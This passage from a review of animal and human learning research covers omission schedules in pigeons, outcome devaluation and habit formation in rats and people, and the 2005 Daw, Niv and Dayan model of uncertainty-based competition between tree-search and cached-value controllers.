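| Sanabria and colleagues | 12 | All | Stayed on | 1.3 pecks a minute on average |

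So even in 1969, most of the birds got food on more than half of their trials. The early and later findings differ, but by less than the difference between being unable to stop pecking and being able to.

What happened to the light after a peck probably doesn't explain this gap. Schwartz's two birds whose light stayed on pecked more than any other researcher's birds, although their light also overlapped with the grain, which may have made it more attractive. Earlier training is a better explanation, since the birds that stopped in 1976 and 2006 had all learned to peck before pecking began to cancel their food. But three of the 1969 birds had also been trained this way, and they kept pecking.

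Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons themselves differed. Some animals approach the cue that predicts food (sign-trackers), while others go to where the food will arrive (goal-trackers). In their computer model, one part attaches value to objects such as the key, while another computes which actions lead to food. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much the first part influences choice. With the weight at 0.9, the simulated pigeons kept pecking and lost almost half their food, like most of the 1969 birds. At 0.2 they soon stopped, like P19 and the pigeons of 2006.

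The model reproduces both results, but Lesaint and colleagues adjusted its settings by hand to obtain the general pattern, and no one had classified the real pigeons beforehand. If sign-trackers and goal-trackers were about equally common, one laboratory would be very unlikely to get nearly all of one type and another nearly all of the other by chance. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge that breeding, housing and training may also have made a difference. To test their explanation, an experimenter could record where each bird goes during ordinary autoshaping and then see whether the sign-trackers lose more food on an omission schedule.

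### Does the approach survive?

The switch behind the key registers a peck only if the bird touches the key. A pigeon might approach the key, peck at the air beside it, and still get its grain despite showing a strong Pavlovian response. Low peck counts, such as those from 2006, would then underestimate the light's effect.

Wessells's observations partly support this reply. When he put several pigeons on a schedule like that of Williams and Williams, they approached the key on almost every trial, even when they did not peck. But food followed approach on the trials without a peck, so reward could have maintained it. He then made approach cancel the food. He watched two pigeons through a window and turned off the light by hand whenever one entered the quarter of the chamber nearest the key, or moved toward the key if it was already there. Both birds stopped approaching altogether but kept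 looking at the key. Because they now got food on every trial, the light predicted food better than before.

Approach that persists when pecking cancels food is therefore weak evidence of Pavlovian control. Wessells also suggested that reward for approaching might explain the pecking, which would be a third explanation for its rise and fall. Throughout its life, a pigeon approaches food, pecks it and eats. If food strengthens one part of this sequence, the rest may grow stronger too. On an omission schedule, food would reward approach on trials without a peck, approach would bring back pecking, and pecking would cancel the food until the bird stopped again.

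Wessells taught three pigeons that a green key came before food and a white key did not, while a clear plastic wall kept them from coming right up to the keys. With the wall gone, the birds approached a key showing a white line, which then changed to plain green or plain white. They pecked at the green key the first time it appeared and turned away from the white one. Wessells concluded that past reward for approaching green had carried over to pecking. But only green had predicted food, so the same result would be expected if the pecking were Pavlovian.

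Wessells's explanation relied on a lifetime of rewarded pecking, which chicks allow us to test better. Experimenters force-fed newly hatched chicks so that they never approached or pecked at food or water, and then trained them on an omission schedule. The chicks still approached a lit key that signaled food and made feeding movements toward it. They made drinking movements toward a key that signaled water, but made neither kind of movement toward a key that signaled sand. Past reward for approaching and pecking at food cannot explain this, because the chicks had never received any.

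It is also unclear why Wessells's two pigeons stopped approaching the key. When the light came on, they moved to the other side of the front of the chamber, where the feeder was, and paced there. They may have learned to avoid the key because approaching it cancelled their food. Or they may have switched from one Pavlovian response to another, approaching the place where food arrived instead of the signal for it. Hershberger's chicks had no such alternative, because the food they lost was itself what they were approaching.

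### Independence and strength

The best evidence that Pavlovian learning can produce an action without reward for that action comes from birds that began to peck under the omission rule. All ten untrained birds in 1969 did so, as did Schwartz's four and the force-fed chicks. The 2006 experiment does not contradict this evidence, because its pigeons already pecked when the omission schedule began, so it concerns only how long pecking lasts. Experimenters have found similar behavior in rats and rabbits, and they still use the schedule with rats, for example in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance*, where touching a lever canceled the reward that the lever signaled.

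No comparable experiment can show instrumental learning without Pavlovian learning. Lewon and Domjan point out that an experimenter can remove the reward for a Pavlovian response but not the cues that accompany a rewarded action.

A pigeon's rate of pecking on an omission schedule is a poor measure of the strength of its Pavlovian control. Each peck removes one of the pairings that sustain pecking, so pecking partly weakens even a strong tendency to peck. Restraint learned from losing food reduces the rate further. Of two birds that both peck on 20 percent of trials, one might have little urge to peck and the other a strong urge that it usually restrains. The white key of Schwartz and Williams offers a way to distinguish them, because it predicted food as often as the red key but pecking it did not cancel the food. The first bird should peck a white key only slightly more than a red one,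 and the second much more. The comparison is imperfect because food sometimes followed a peck at the white key and could have rewarded it.

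## 1981 to 2005: telling goal-directed actions from habits

An omission schedule can reveal Pavlovian control, but it doesn't show why an animal performs an action that does earn food. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, used outcome devaluation to test whether rats know which food they earn by pressing a lever.

### One experiment, step by step

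Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. In the first experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the second they alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and others an aversion to the free food. When the rats later had the lever but got no food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less.

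To create an aversion, experimenters let a rat eat the food and then inject the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, a 2025 study, some rats went through five two-day cycles. On one day they ate one food for 15 minutes before a lithium injection, and on the other day they ate another food before a harmless injection of salt water. The rats had no lever to press during these sessions, so sickness never followed a press and could not punish it.

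The free food in the 1981 experiments helped control for the general effects of sickness. Sickness might make a rat sluggish or wary of all food, and it would then press less whether or not it knew what pressing earned. Adams and Dickinson's control rats had also been sick and had also learned to avoid a food. The groups differed only in whether that was the free food or the food earned by pressing, so the difference in pressing must have come from something the rats had learned about the lever and the particular food it earned.

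After the test, the experimenters let the rats work for food again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. This check matters most when a rat keeps pressing, because a rat that still likes the food has no reason to stop.

The other method is to let the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test. This needs no drug, but the effect wears off and the rat also becomes less hungry in general. To control for the general loss of hunger, comparison rats fill up on a different food. In *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, rats could eat freely for an hour from one of the two foods they had worked for. They ate less of that food and worked less for it, both immediately afterwards and two hours later.

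Thorndike's account cannot explain why Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less, because the rats had never received food they already found disgusting after pressing it.

### Extended training and its exceptions

In 1982 Adams reported that rats with much longer training kept pressing the lever after the reward was devalued. Other laboratories have since found the same effect of longer training. Bouton (2021) estimates in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that it takes about 360 rewarded presses when the lever is available throughout each session.

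Dickinson's 1985 account explained the shift from goal-directed action to habit by the rat's experience of how food varies with its rate of pressing. On a ratio schedule, a rat might earn a pellet for every tenth press. Pressing 20 times a minute brings two pellets and pressing 40 times brings four, so the rat can learn that pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, a pellet might become available every 30 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. The rat then gets nearly two pellets a minute at 20 presses and hardly any more at 40. As the account predicts, rats form habits faster on interval schedules. Long training has a similar effect on any schedule, because a practiced rat presses at a steady rate and rarely finds out what happens when it presses less.

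Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found an exception in 1985. They trained rats to perform two actions, one for pellets and the other for sucrose, and then paired one of the foods with illness. The rats cut back on the action that had earned that food, even after extensive training. Drummond and Niv offer two explanations. A rat that divides its time between two actions gets half as much practice at each, and a rat choosing between two actions with similar cached values may have to think about the outcomes to decide. Dickinson's account suggests a third explanation, that the rat keeps experiencing the link between each action and its outcome because it stops earning the first food whenever it switches to the second action.

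Training with two foods does not guarantee goal-directed control, however. In the 2025 study, rats pressed two levers for two foods over 15 sessions, but only one lever was present at a time. Rats that could earn food every 15 seconds on average kept pressing for a food that had since made them sick, while rats that could earn it only every 90 seconds pressed less.

Mark Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont found that extensive training with a single action does not always produce a habit. Rats could earn food by pressing only while a 30-second tone was on, and they remained sensitive to devaluation after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. Dickinson's account can explain this, because pressing and food stayed correlated: the rats pressed and ate during the tone and did neither in the silence. But about half of the tones had passed without a reward. When the experimenters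 ensured that every tone brought at least one pellet, with the same total number of rewarded presses, the rats did form a habit. Dickinson's account does not explain this difference, because pressing was still correlated with food.

Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable, and that an action performed without attention becomes a habit. An exception occurred when the signal was the lever sliding into the chamber instead of a tone. Rats then formed habits whether or not every signal led to food.

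### Learning that a food has gone bad

A rat that felt sick after drinking sucrose may not yet know that it dislikes it. In experiments that Bernard Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then received lithium, which made them ill. When tested without sucrose, they pressed less than control rats only if they had drunk sucrose again between the illness and the test. A single pairing should have been enough if the rats had just learned that sucrose predicts illness. Balleine and Dickinson concluded that the illness leaves a hidden association, and that the rat discovers the food's new value only when it next tastes it. They called this discovery incentive learning.

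Rescorla's results in 1992 and 1994 seemed to contradict them. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After a single illness paired with one of the foods, they performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they had not tasted it again.

The difference may have come from a flap that rats in the Cambridge chambers had to push to reach the food tray. After the illness, they pushed it less even if they had not tasted the food again. Rescorla's chambers had no such flap. Balleine and colleagues therefore suspected that devaluation immediately weakens the last action before eating, while earlier actions change only after incentive learning.

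Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested this by removing the panel and requiring two actions in a fixed order. Half of their 16 rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. After a single session with sucrose, eight rats received a lithium injection immediately, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate it with the sucrose. In the test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first just as often. In another experiment, all the rats received lithium immediately, and half of them then tasted the sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

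Balleine and colleagues concluded that Pavlovian expectation of the reward influences actions close to it, while actions further away depend on the reward's value as the animal has experienced it. This makes the devaluation test harder to interpret. If a rat presses less after devaluation, the drop may partly reflect a loss of Pavlovian motivation. A rat that keeps pressing may still be goal-directed but not yet have learned the food's new value.

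Drummond and Niv interpret the persistence of the first action in such a chain as habit, arguing that planning becomes less certain when the reward is further away. But the rats performed the first action less after the second taste of sucrose. This counts against habit, because they had not performed the action between tasting the sucrose and taking the test, so a cached value for it should not have changed.

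Incomplete incentive learning can also look like a habit after long training. In experiments published in 1995, rats learned to press for pellets while hungry, then ate some pellets while full. This experience reduced pressing after moderate training but not after long training. The difference came from how often the rats had eaten pellets while hungry, not how often they had pressed. When the experimenters let overtrained rats eat more pellets while full, the rats pressed less.

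### Damage that removes one kind of control

If habits and goal-directed actions depend on different processes, brain damage might remove one and spare the other. Researchers concentrated on two regions of the rat brain. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front, includes the prelimbic area and the infralimbic area below it. The dorsal striatum, deeper in the brain, has an inner (dorsomedial) and an outer (dorsolateral) part. Balleine and Dickinson examined the prelimbic area in 1998. Killcross and Coutureau compared it with the infralimbic area in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003). Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Balleine studied the two parts of the striatum in 2004 and 2005.

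| Damaged region | Training that reveals the effect | Intact rats after devaluation | Damaged rats after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex | Moderate | Pressed less | Kept pressing |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Moderate | Pressed less | Kept pressing |
| Infralimbic cortex | Extended | Kept pressing | Pressed less |
| Dorsolateral striatum | Extended | Kept pressing | Pressed less |

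This pattern is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area removes the first ability and spares the second, and damage to another area does the reverse. Rats with infralimbic or dorsolateral damage adapted to devaluation better than healthy rats with the same training, which general impairment cannot explain. The prelimbic and dorsomedial results alone would be weak evidence for two controllers, because planning might be the harder task, in which case almost any damage would disrupt it first.

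According to Dolan and Dayan, prelimbic damage disrupts goal-directed control only if it occurs before training, so the area seems necessary for learning what outcome an action produces but not for using that knowledge later. They add that no direct pathway is known from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum. If the two regions form one habit system, they must communicate indirectly.

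Later work has made the infralimbic cortex's role less clear. Bouton describes an experiment in which rats were trained extensively on one action in one chamber and moderately on another action in a second chamber. Temporarily silencing the infralimbic cortex suppressed only the extensively trained action, as the habit theory predicts, while silencing the prelimbic cortex suppressed only the moderately trained one. But devaluation tests showed that both actions were goal-directed. The infralimbic cortex may therefore support well-practiced behavior, whether habitual or goal-directed.

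### Defining a habit by what is missing

In the devaluation test, an action is classed as a habit if devaluing the food does not reduce it, but this result can have other causes. The rat may still like the food, it may not have learned the food's new value, or damage or stress may have weakened its goal-directed control without strengthening its habits. Experimenters can rule out some of these possibilities with additional measurements.

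One way to check that a food aversion has worked is to measure how often the rats visit the food tray. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the food visited the tray less than control rats did, but kept pressing the lever in the same test. The aversion had therefore worked, even though it did not affect lever pressing.

Direct evidence that a particular stimulus triggers a particular response is better still. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study, rats learned to press one lever in response to one stimulus and another lever in response to a different stimulus. Some of the rats were then given lithium injections after eating sucrose pellets. They came to eat far fewer pellets, and the experience also gave them the chance to learn the pellets' new value. In the test without food, these rats pressed the correct lever for each stimulus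 as much as the control rats did. When pressing produced pellets again, they pressed less than the controls. Their persistence was therefore specific to each stimulus, as Thorndike's bond requires, and did not come from indifference to sickness.

### Habits that turn back into goal-directed actions

Bouton's experiments suggest that animals that have learned a habit still know the action's outcome. Some theories, however, treat habit as the final stage of learning. Omar Perez and Dickinson, for example, recently proposed a mathematical model in which learning a habit erases knowledge of the outcome.

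His group trained rats until pressing had become a habit, then switched their food for a single session, from grain pellets to sucrose or the reverse. When the group later devalued the original food, these rats pressed less, while rats that had not experienced the switch kept pressing. In another experiment, the group devalued the food first, then gave the rats an unexpected half-hour meal of a different pellet in their home cages just before the test. This meal also made them press less for the devalued food.

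Moving the rats had the same effect. Rats that had formed a habit in one chamber were sensitive to devaluation when tested in a chamber with a different smell, look and floor. The experimenters had paired the food with illness in both chambers, so the rats had learned to dislike it in both. Goal-directed control carried over to a new chamber more easily than habit did. Bouton compares this with extinction, in which an animal stops performing an action that no longer earns food but often starts again somewhere else. In both cases, the later learning suppresses the earlier learning in one setting without erasing it.

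Neural recordings fit this view. *Orbitofrontal cortex spontaneously recovers latent information about outcomes upon devaluation* (2025) tracked single neurons in rats that learned which response and which flavored reward went with each odor. Over long training, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, came to reflect mainly what the task required. Information about the flavors reappeared when the experimenters devalued one of them.

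### Trying to overtrain people

The dispute over overtraining is sharpest in research on people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, 16 for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one snack until it lost its appeal. When tested afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing. This was the first experiment to produce in people the pattern seen in rats.

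de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures to show the effect of overtraining. In one of their experiments, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. One group had two trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants so, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. Longer training did not make this more likely. It also made no difference when the threat was a loud noise, when participants worked for rewards in a computer task, or in two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

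These failures also matter for psychiatry. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often continue to respond after devaluation, and many researchers took this as a sign of overactive habits. De Wit and colleagues argue that if the tests are not sensitive to how well a person has practiced a response, the patients' persistence more likely reflects weak goal-directed control.

Two later attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also found no effect of longer training. In both, however, most participants failed to adjust to devaluation after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training makes no difference.

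Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that those participants had still wanted the food. People who feel full know they don't have to eat the snacks they earn, and they may want some for later. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and trained 107 students for either one day or three. They then told the students that one of the two items would now cost them money. Both groups sharply reduced their pressing for the costly item, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. When the researchers sorted participants by how much they had adjusted, the group that adjusted strongly included 31 of the 55 students trained for one day and 40 of the 52 trained for three, whereas overtraining should make strong adjustment less common.

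Participants who rated the two items as more similar in appeal also adjusted their behavior less. The correlation was 0.32 in the new data, and 0.20 and 0.28 when Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the two earlier experiments. Ineffective devaluation therefore probably explains part of the apparent habit in those experiments, but correlations this small leave most of the variation unexplained.

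Stronger devaluation also makes the results harder to interpret, because the prospect of losing money gives people a reason to suppress a habit as well as to abandon a goal. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which cues prompted people to perform actions associated with particular rewards. Weak devaluation left these tendencies intact, while strong devaluation substantially disrupted them. A person who stops pressing may therefore have no habit, or may be overriding one. In experiments with time pressure, the same people responded habitually when they had to answer quickly and according to their goals when they had longer to prepare, which favors the second explanation for at least some tasks.

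A different kind of test has not revealed an overtraining effect either. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the consequences of the action instead of the value of the reward. In their first experiment, 50 students learned over three days that responding to a shape earned coins with probability 0.6 and that not responding earned nothing. They practiced with one shape in 24 two-minute blocks and with another in 6. Then, without warning, not responding began to earn coins with probability 0.9, while responding still earned them with probability 0.6. The students had been responding in about 90 percent of the available seconds, but this fell to 38 percent for the shape they had practiced more and 36 percent for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of overtraining.

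A few days in a laboratory may be too short for people to form habits. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* raises the possibility that they need weeks or months of repetition. In its experiments, repetition made responses feel more automatic to participants but did not make them respond more habitually. Participants who reported more automaticity did make more habitual errors. Bouton suggests instead that de Wit and colleagues' participants may have formed habits, but that some feature of the test, such as a surprising announcement, turned these back into goal-directed actions. To test this, an experimenter would have to find the feature, remove it and see whether the habit returns.

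The most promising recent result came from giving people less to learn. In *Goal-Direction and Habit in Human and Nonhuman Behavioral Sequences (Behavior Chains)*, Thrailkill, Elste and colleagues (2025) trained rats and people to make two responses in sequence, each with its own signal, for a reward. They then had them make the second response alone, without reward, until it weakened, and tested whether the first response weakened too. In rats it did after moderate training but not after extended training. In people who had learned three sequences, the first response weakened however long they had trained, but in those who had learned only one, it did not weaken after extended training. This matches the older finding that rats with two actions and two foods are slow to form habits. The evidence is indirect because the experimenters made the second response useless rather than changing the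 value of the reward.

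## 2005: giving control to the more certain of two controllers

By 2005, experimenters knew several conditions under which a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, but no theory explained them all. That year, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed one in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They asked why a brain should have more than one controller for learned actions, and which controller the animal should follow when two favor different actions.

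Tree search and cached values are two ways of estimating the same quantity, the reward that an action will eventually bring. They are inaccurate under different conditions, so an animal that has both can use whichever is likely to be more accurate at the time. To do this, it needs some measure of how far to trust each estimate, and Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain tracks its uncertainty about each one.

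### The task as a tree

Daw and colleagues reduced the usual experiment to four situations, or states. The rat starts in the chamber with an empty food tray. If it presses the lever, a pellet drops into the tray, and if it then goes to the tray, it eats the pellet. If it goes to the tray before pressing, or presses again instead of collecting the pellet, the trial ends without food.

Two functions describe this task. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. R(s) is the probability of reward in a state that ends the trial, which is 1 for eating the pellet and 0 for ending without food. To represent devaluation, Daw and colleagues lowered R for eating the pellet, so this probability also stands for how much the rat wants the food. The value of an action is then:

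Q(s, a) = R(s), if the trial ends in state s

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′), otherwise

The sum covers every state the action might lead to, and "max" gives the value of the best action available in each state. Q is therefore the probability of eventually getting a reward if the rat takes this action now and makes the best choices afterwards.

The definition is recursive. The value of each step depends on the value of the next, so the calculation starts from the end. Suppose the rat has learned that pressing delivers a pellet with probability 0.9 and that going to the tray then secures it with probability 0.9. If eating the pellet is worth 1, going to the tray is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and pressing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the pellet becomes worthless, the same calculation gives 0 for both actions. A cache holds only the results, 0.9 and 0.81, which devaluation does not change.

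### Uncertainty and risk

The rat has to learn T and R from a limited number of trials. Most reinforcement learning methods keep a single best guess for each Q. Daw and colleagues used Bayesian versions, in which each controller keeps a whole probability distribution for each action:

P(Q(s, a) = q | data)

The distribution gives the probability that each number q from 0 to 1 is the true value, given the animal's experience. Its mean is the estimate. Its variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate, measures the uncertainty.

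Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds, whereas risk is the randomness of the outcomes themselves. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet on a random half of presses. A rat that has pressed four times and earned two pellets should estimate the probability at 0.5, but the true figure could easily be 0.4 or 0.6. If the rat began by treating every probability as equally likely, the variance of its estimate is 0.036. After 100 presses and 50 pellets, the estimate is still 0.5, but the variance has fallen to 0.002. The rat now knows the odds well, though the outcome of each press is as random as before. In a companion chapter, *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) call the ignorance "internal" uncertainty and the randomness "external" uncertainty, and only the internal kind determines which controller prevails.

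### Where the errors come from

The tree-search controller (the "tree") keeps a distribution over possible versions of T and R and searches them to work out each action's value. The caching controller (the "cache") has no such model. After each step, it adjusts the distribution stored for the last action to agree better with the one stored for the next state. Computer scientists call this bootstrapping because the controller trains one estimate on another.

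Bootstrapping spreads information slowly. With ordinary cached values, a learning rate of 0.2 and a pellet worth 1, the first rewarded trial raises the value of going to the tray from 0 to 0.2. The value of pressing stays at 0, because going to the tray still had a value of 0 when the rat pressed. The value of pressing rises to 0.04 on the second trial and 0.104 on the third, when the value of going to the tray reaches 0.488. Tree search can use the first trial at once, because a rat that has seen a press deliver a pellet and a visit to the tray secure it can link the two steps.

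With unlimited time and memory, tree search would always be at least as accurate as the cache. But an animal cannot explore every branch of a large tree, so it must take shortcuts such as pruning, where it ignores some branches and may miss a reward or a danger. Daw and colleagues represented the effect of pruning, rather than simulating it, by adding variance at each step of the search, which they called computational noise. An action two steps from food therefore gets a less reliable value than an action one step away. Looking up a cached value involves little such noise.

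Both controllers also gradually give old observations less weight, because the task may change without warning. Neither variance therefore ever falls to zero. Discounting old observations hurts the cache more, because the cache needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

### The rule at work

For each action, the animal uses the mean from whichever controller has the smaller variance, regardless of which mean is higher. For example, it uses a reliable estimate of 0.3 rather than an unreliable estimate of 0.9. The softmax rule then converts the chosen values into probabilities of taking each action. The controllers are compared separately for each action, so one can supply the value of pressing while the other supplies the value of going to the tray.

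The variances in this table are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Action | Stage of training | Variance in the tree | Variance in the cache | Controller that sets the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever | Early | 0.020 | 0.030 | Tree |
| Pressing the lever | Late | 0.015 | 0.012 | Cache |
| Going to the tray | Late | 0.010 | 0.012 | Tree |

Experience reduces the variance of both controllers, but it reduces the cache's more. By late training, the extra step of search adds 0.005 to the tree's variance for pressing, which is enough to give the cache control as the more certain controller. Going to the tray takes one less step to evaluate, so the tree keeps control of that action.

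If both controllers value pressing at 0.8 and going straight to the empty tray at 0.1, and the softmax parameter μ is 5, the rat presses with probability 0.97. Devaluing the pellets lowers the tree's value for pressing to 0.1 but leaves the cached value at 0.8. Early in training, when the tree's value is used, the probability of pressing drops to 0.5. Late in training, when the cached value is used, it stays at 0.97. The overtrained rat may therefore press out of habit and then leave the pellet in the tray. Daw and colleagues note in their chapter that experimenters have seen animals perform the first action of a sequence and omit the second.

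### What the simulations reproduced

Daw and colleagues ran the one-lever task 250 times, with up to about 100 rewarded trials per run. Both controllers began equally uncertain. Early in training, the tree had the smaller variance for both actions. With more training, the cache came to have the smaller variance for pressing, but not for going to the tray. Devaluation therefore reduced pressing only after short training, but reduced visits to the tray after both short and long training.

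They then ran a second task 1,000 times. Pressing a lever earned one food and pulling a chain earned another, roughly as in the experiments where overtrained rats remained goal-directed. The simulated animal had to divide its experience among more states and actions, and older observations counted for less, so it never had much recent evidence about any one state or action. The tree-search controller kept control of even the lever press, however long the training lasted.

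One rule thus reproduced the effects of training, distance from reward and task complexity. The rat evidence is weakest for the effect of distance, as Daw and colleagues acknowledged. In the experiment they relied on, overtrained rats visited the tray less after devaluation, but the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis combined healthy rats with two groups that had brain damage.

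The result also depends heavily on the computational noise. The cache would never overtake the tree without this noise, and would take over visits to the tray as well if there were enough of it. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, objected that this single quantity stands in for every limit on planning, including time, working memory and energy. They also pointed out that the tree in the 2005 model keeps searching even when the cache sets the value, so the model doesn't explain why an animal would respond faster as it forms a habit. Yet rats pause and look from side to side at a fork in a maze early in training, and do so much less after long practice.

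The model also has difficulty with the very start of training. It predicts that tree search controls behavior from the beginning, so the least trained animals should be goal-directed. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, with 10 or 11 rats in each group. They then let the rats eat their fill of the food they had earned and tested them without food. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less. The model predicts the insensitivity after 16 days, which it attributes to habit, but not the insensitivity after 2 days. Perhaps two days were too few for the rats to learn which lever produced which food. In that case the model is wrong about how quickly tree search becomes useful, though it could still be right about what happens later.

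### A new explanation for the second taste

Daw and colleagues also used the model to give a new explanation of incentive learning, the finding that a rat may keep working for a food that has made it ill until it tastes that food again. On the standard account, the goal-directed controller is in charge throughout and learns from the second taste that the food is now unpleasant. In their account, the tree lowers the food's value immediately after the illness but becomes less certain of that value, because the rat has not eaten the food since then. The cache stores its uncertainty along with its values, so its variance does not change. If the two variances were close before the illness, the cache now has the smaller one and habit takes over. Tasting the food again confirms its low value, reduces the tree's variance and returns control to the tree.

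This could put two actions in the same sequence under different controllers, as the illustrative numbers show. Early in training, the tree's variance for pressing is 0.020 and the cache's is 0.030. If the untested change in the food adds 0.012 to the tree's variance, it rises to 0.032, above the cache's, and the rat presses out of habit. If the tree's variance for going to the tray starts at 0.015 and the cache's is also 0.030, the same addition raises the tree's variance only to 0.027, so the rat avoids the tray straight away.

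Balleine and colleagues had found this pattern in rats that performed two actions in a fixed order. Devaluing the food reduced the second action at once, but reduced the first only after the rats had tasted the food again. The first action looked unlike a habit, because another taste could not have changed its cached value. In the model, that value stays the same but stops determining what the rat does. The model also explains why devaluation affected Rescorla's rats, which worked for two foods with two actions, without a second taste. In a task that complex, the tree is so much more certain than the cache that it keeps control despite the added uncertainty.

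This last explanation does not cover every experiment with two actions. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, a 2022 review, describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for liquid sucrose. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, the rats did not work harder for the sucrose until they had drunk some while thirsty. According to the 2005 model, the tree-search controller should have been clearly more certain here too. The model could still fit this result if a change from hunger to thirst creates much more uncertainty than an illness does, but Daw and colleagues deliberately ignored the differences between such treatments.

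The two accounts of incentive learning make different predictions about rats with damage to the habit system. If habit keeps a food's bad value from affecting behavior until the rat tastes the food again, these rats should stop working for the food without a second taste. On the standard account, the damage should make no difference. Daw and colleagues called the first prediction a strong one, but no published experiment seems to test it directly. Experiments that build up an aversion over several rounds of illness cannot test it, because the rat tastes the food again in every round after the first. The standard account is still in use. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, a 2018 study of mice, and the 2022 review both attribute the effect of tasting a food in a new state of hunger to an updated value.

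### Changing tasks and mental load

Another prediction was that unexpected changes in a task should favor tree search, because they make old data irrelevant and leave both controllers with less data to use. Simon and Daw worked out this prediction in more detail and tested it on people in their 2011 paper, *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*.

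They began with an action that leads to one of two places, A or B, with equal probability. The rewards at A and B drift over time. A model-based learner that knows the odds can track the two rewards separately and average them. A model-free learner keeps a single value for the action, so the difference between A and B acts as extra noise. Let σ (sigma) be the typical drift in the action's value from one trial to the next, and ε (epsilon) the typical noise in a single observed reward. The smallest variance that the model-based learner can reach is:

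U = (σ√(σ² + 4ε²) + σ²) / 2

For the model-free learner, the sum under the root also includes d², where d is the difference between the rewards at A and B. With σ and ε both at 0.1 and d at 1, the variance is 0.016 for the model-based learner and 0.056 for the model-free one. Simon and Daw then calculated how often each learner would pick the better of two actions. The model-based learner's advantage was greatest when rewards changed quickly and each observation had little noise.

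In the experiment, 55 people made 500 choices each on a picture of a rotating disc. At each of four positions, they chose between two squares, received between zero and five coins, and saw the disc turn to a new position, which was the expected one 70 percent of the time. How fast the rewards drifted and how noisy they were varied from person to person. Simon and Daw analyzed the 50 people who switched between the two squares often enough. They measured how much each choice depended on the coins that followed the same choice last time, as model-free learning implies, and how much it depended on the latest coins seen at the position where the choice usually led, as model-based learning implies.

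People used both kinds of information. Those whose rewards drifted faster showed less model-free influence, and those whose rewards were noisier showed less model-based influence. The balance shifted in the predicted direction each time, but only because one influence was weaker, while the other was about the same. The experiment supports the idea that the pace of change affects the balance between controllers. It does not show that people compare variances, because Simon and Daw derived their predictions from how much reward each method would earn.

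The 2005 model has trouble explaining two of Bouton's findings. The first, that rats' habits became goal-directed again after an unexpected change of food, seems to fit the prediction, but in one experiment the surprise was an unusual meal in the home cage. This taught the rats nothing new about the lever, so it should not have changed either controller's uncertainty about pressing. The second finding is that rats stay goal-directed when only a random half of tones bring food. A known chance of one half is a risk, and risk alone does not affect the model's choice of controller. A rat does need more trials to estimate a probability near 0.5 precisely than one near 1, but this applies to the tree as well as the cache. Bouton's own explanation relies on attention, which the model does not include.

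Daw and colleagues also expected a demanding second task to make tree search less reliable and so favor habit. *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, a 2015 study, cites evidence that mental load impairs model-based reasoning in people. But if practice makes planning automatic, as the study concludes, the noise in tree search should decrease with training, whereas the 2005 model keeps it constant. A well-practiced person could then plan with little effort and would have less reason to rely on habit.

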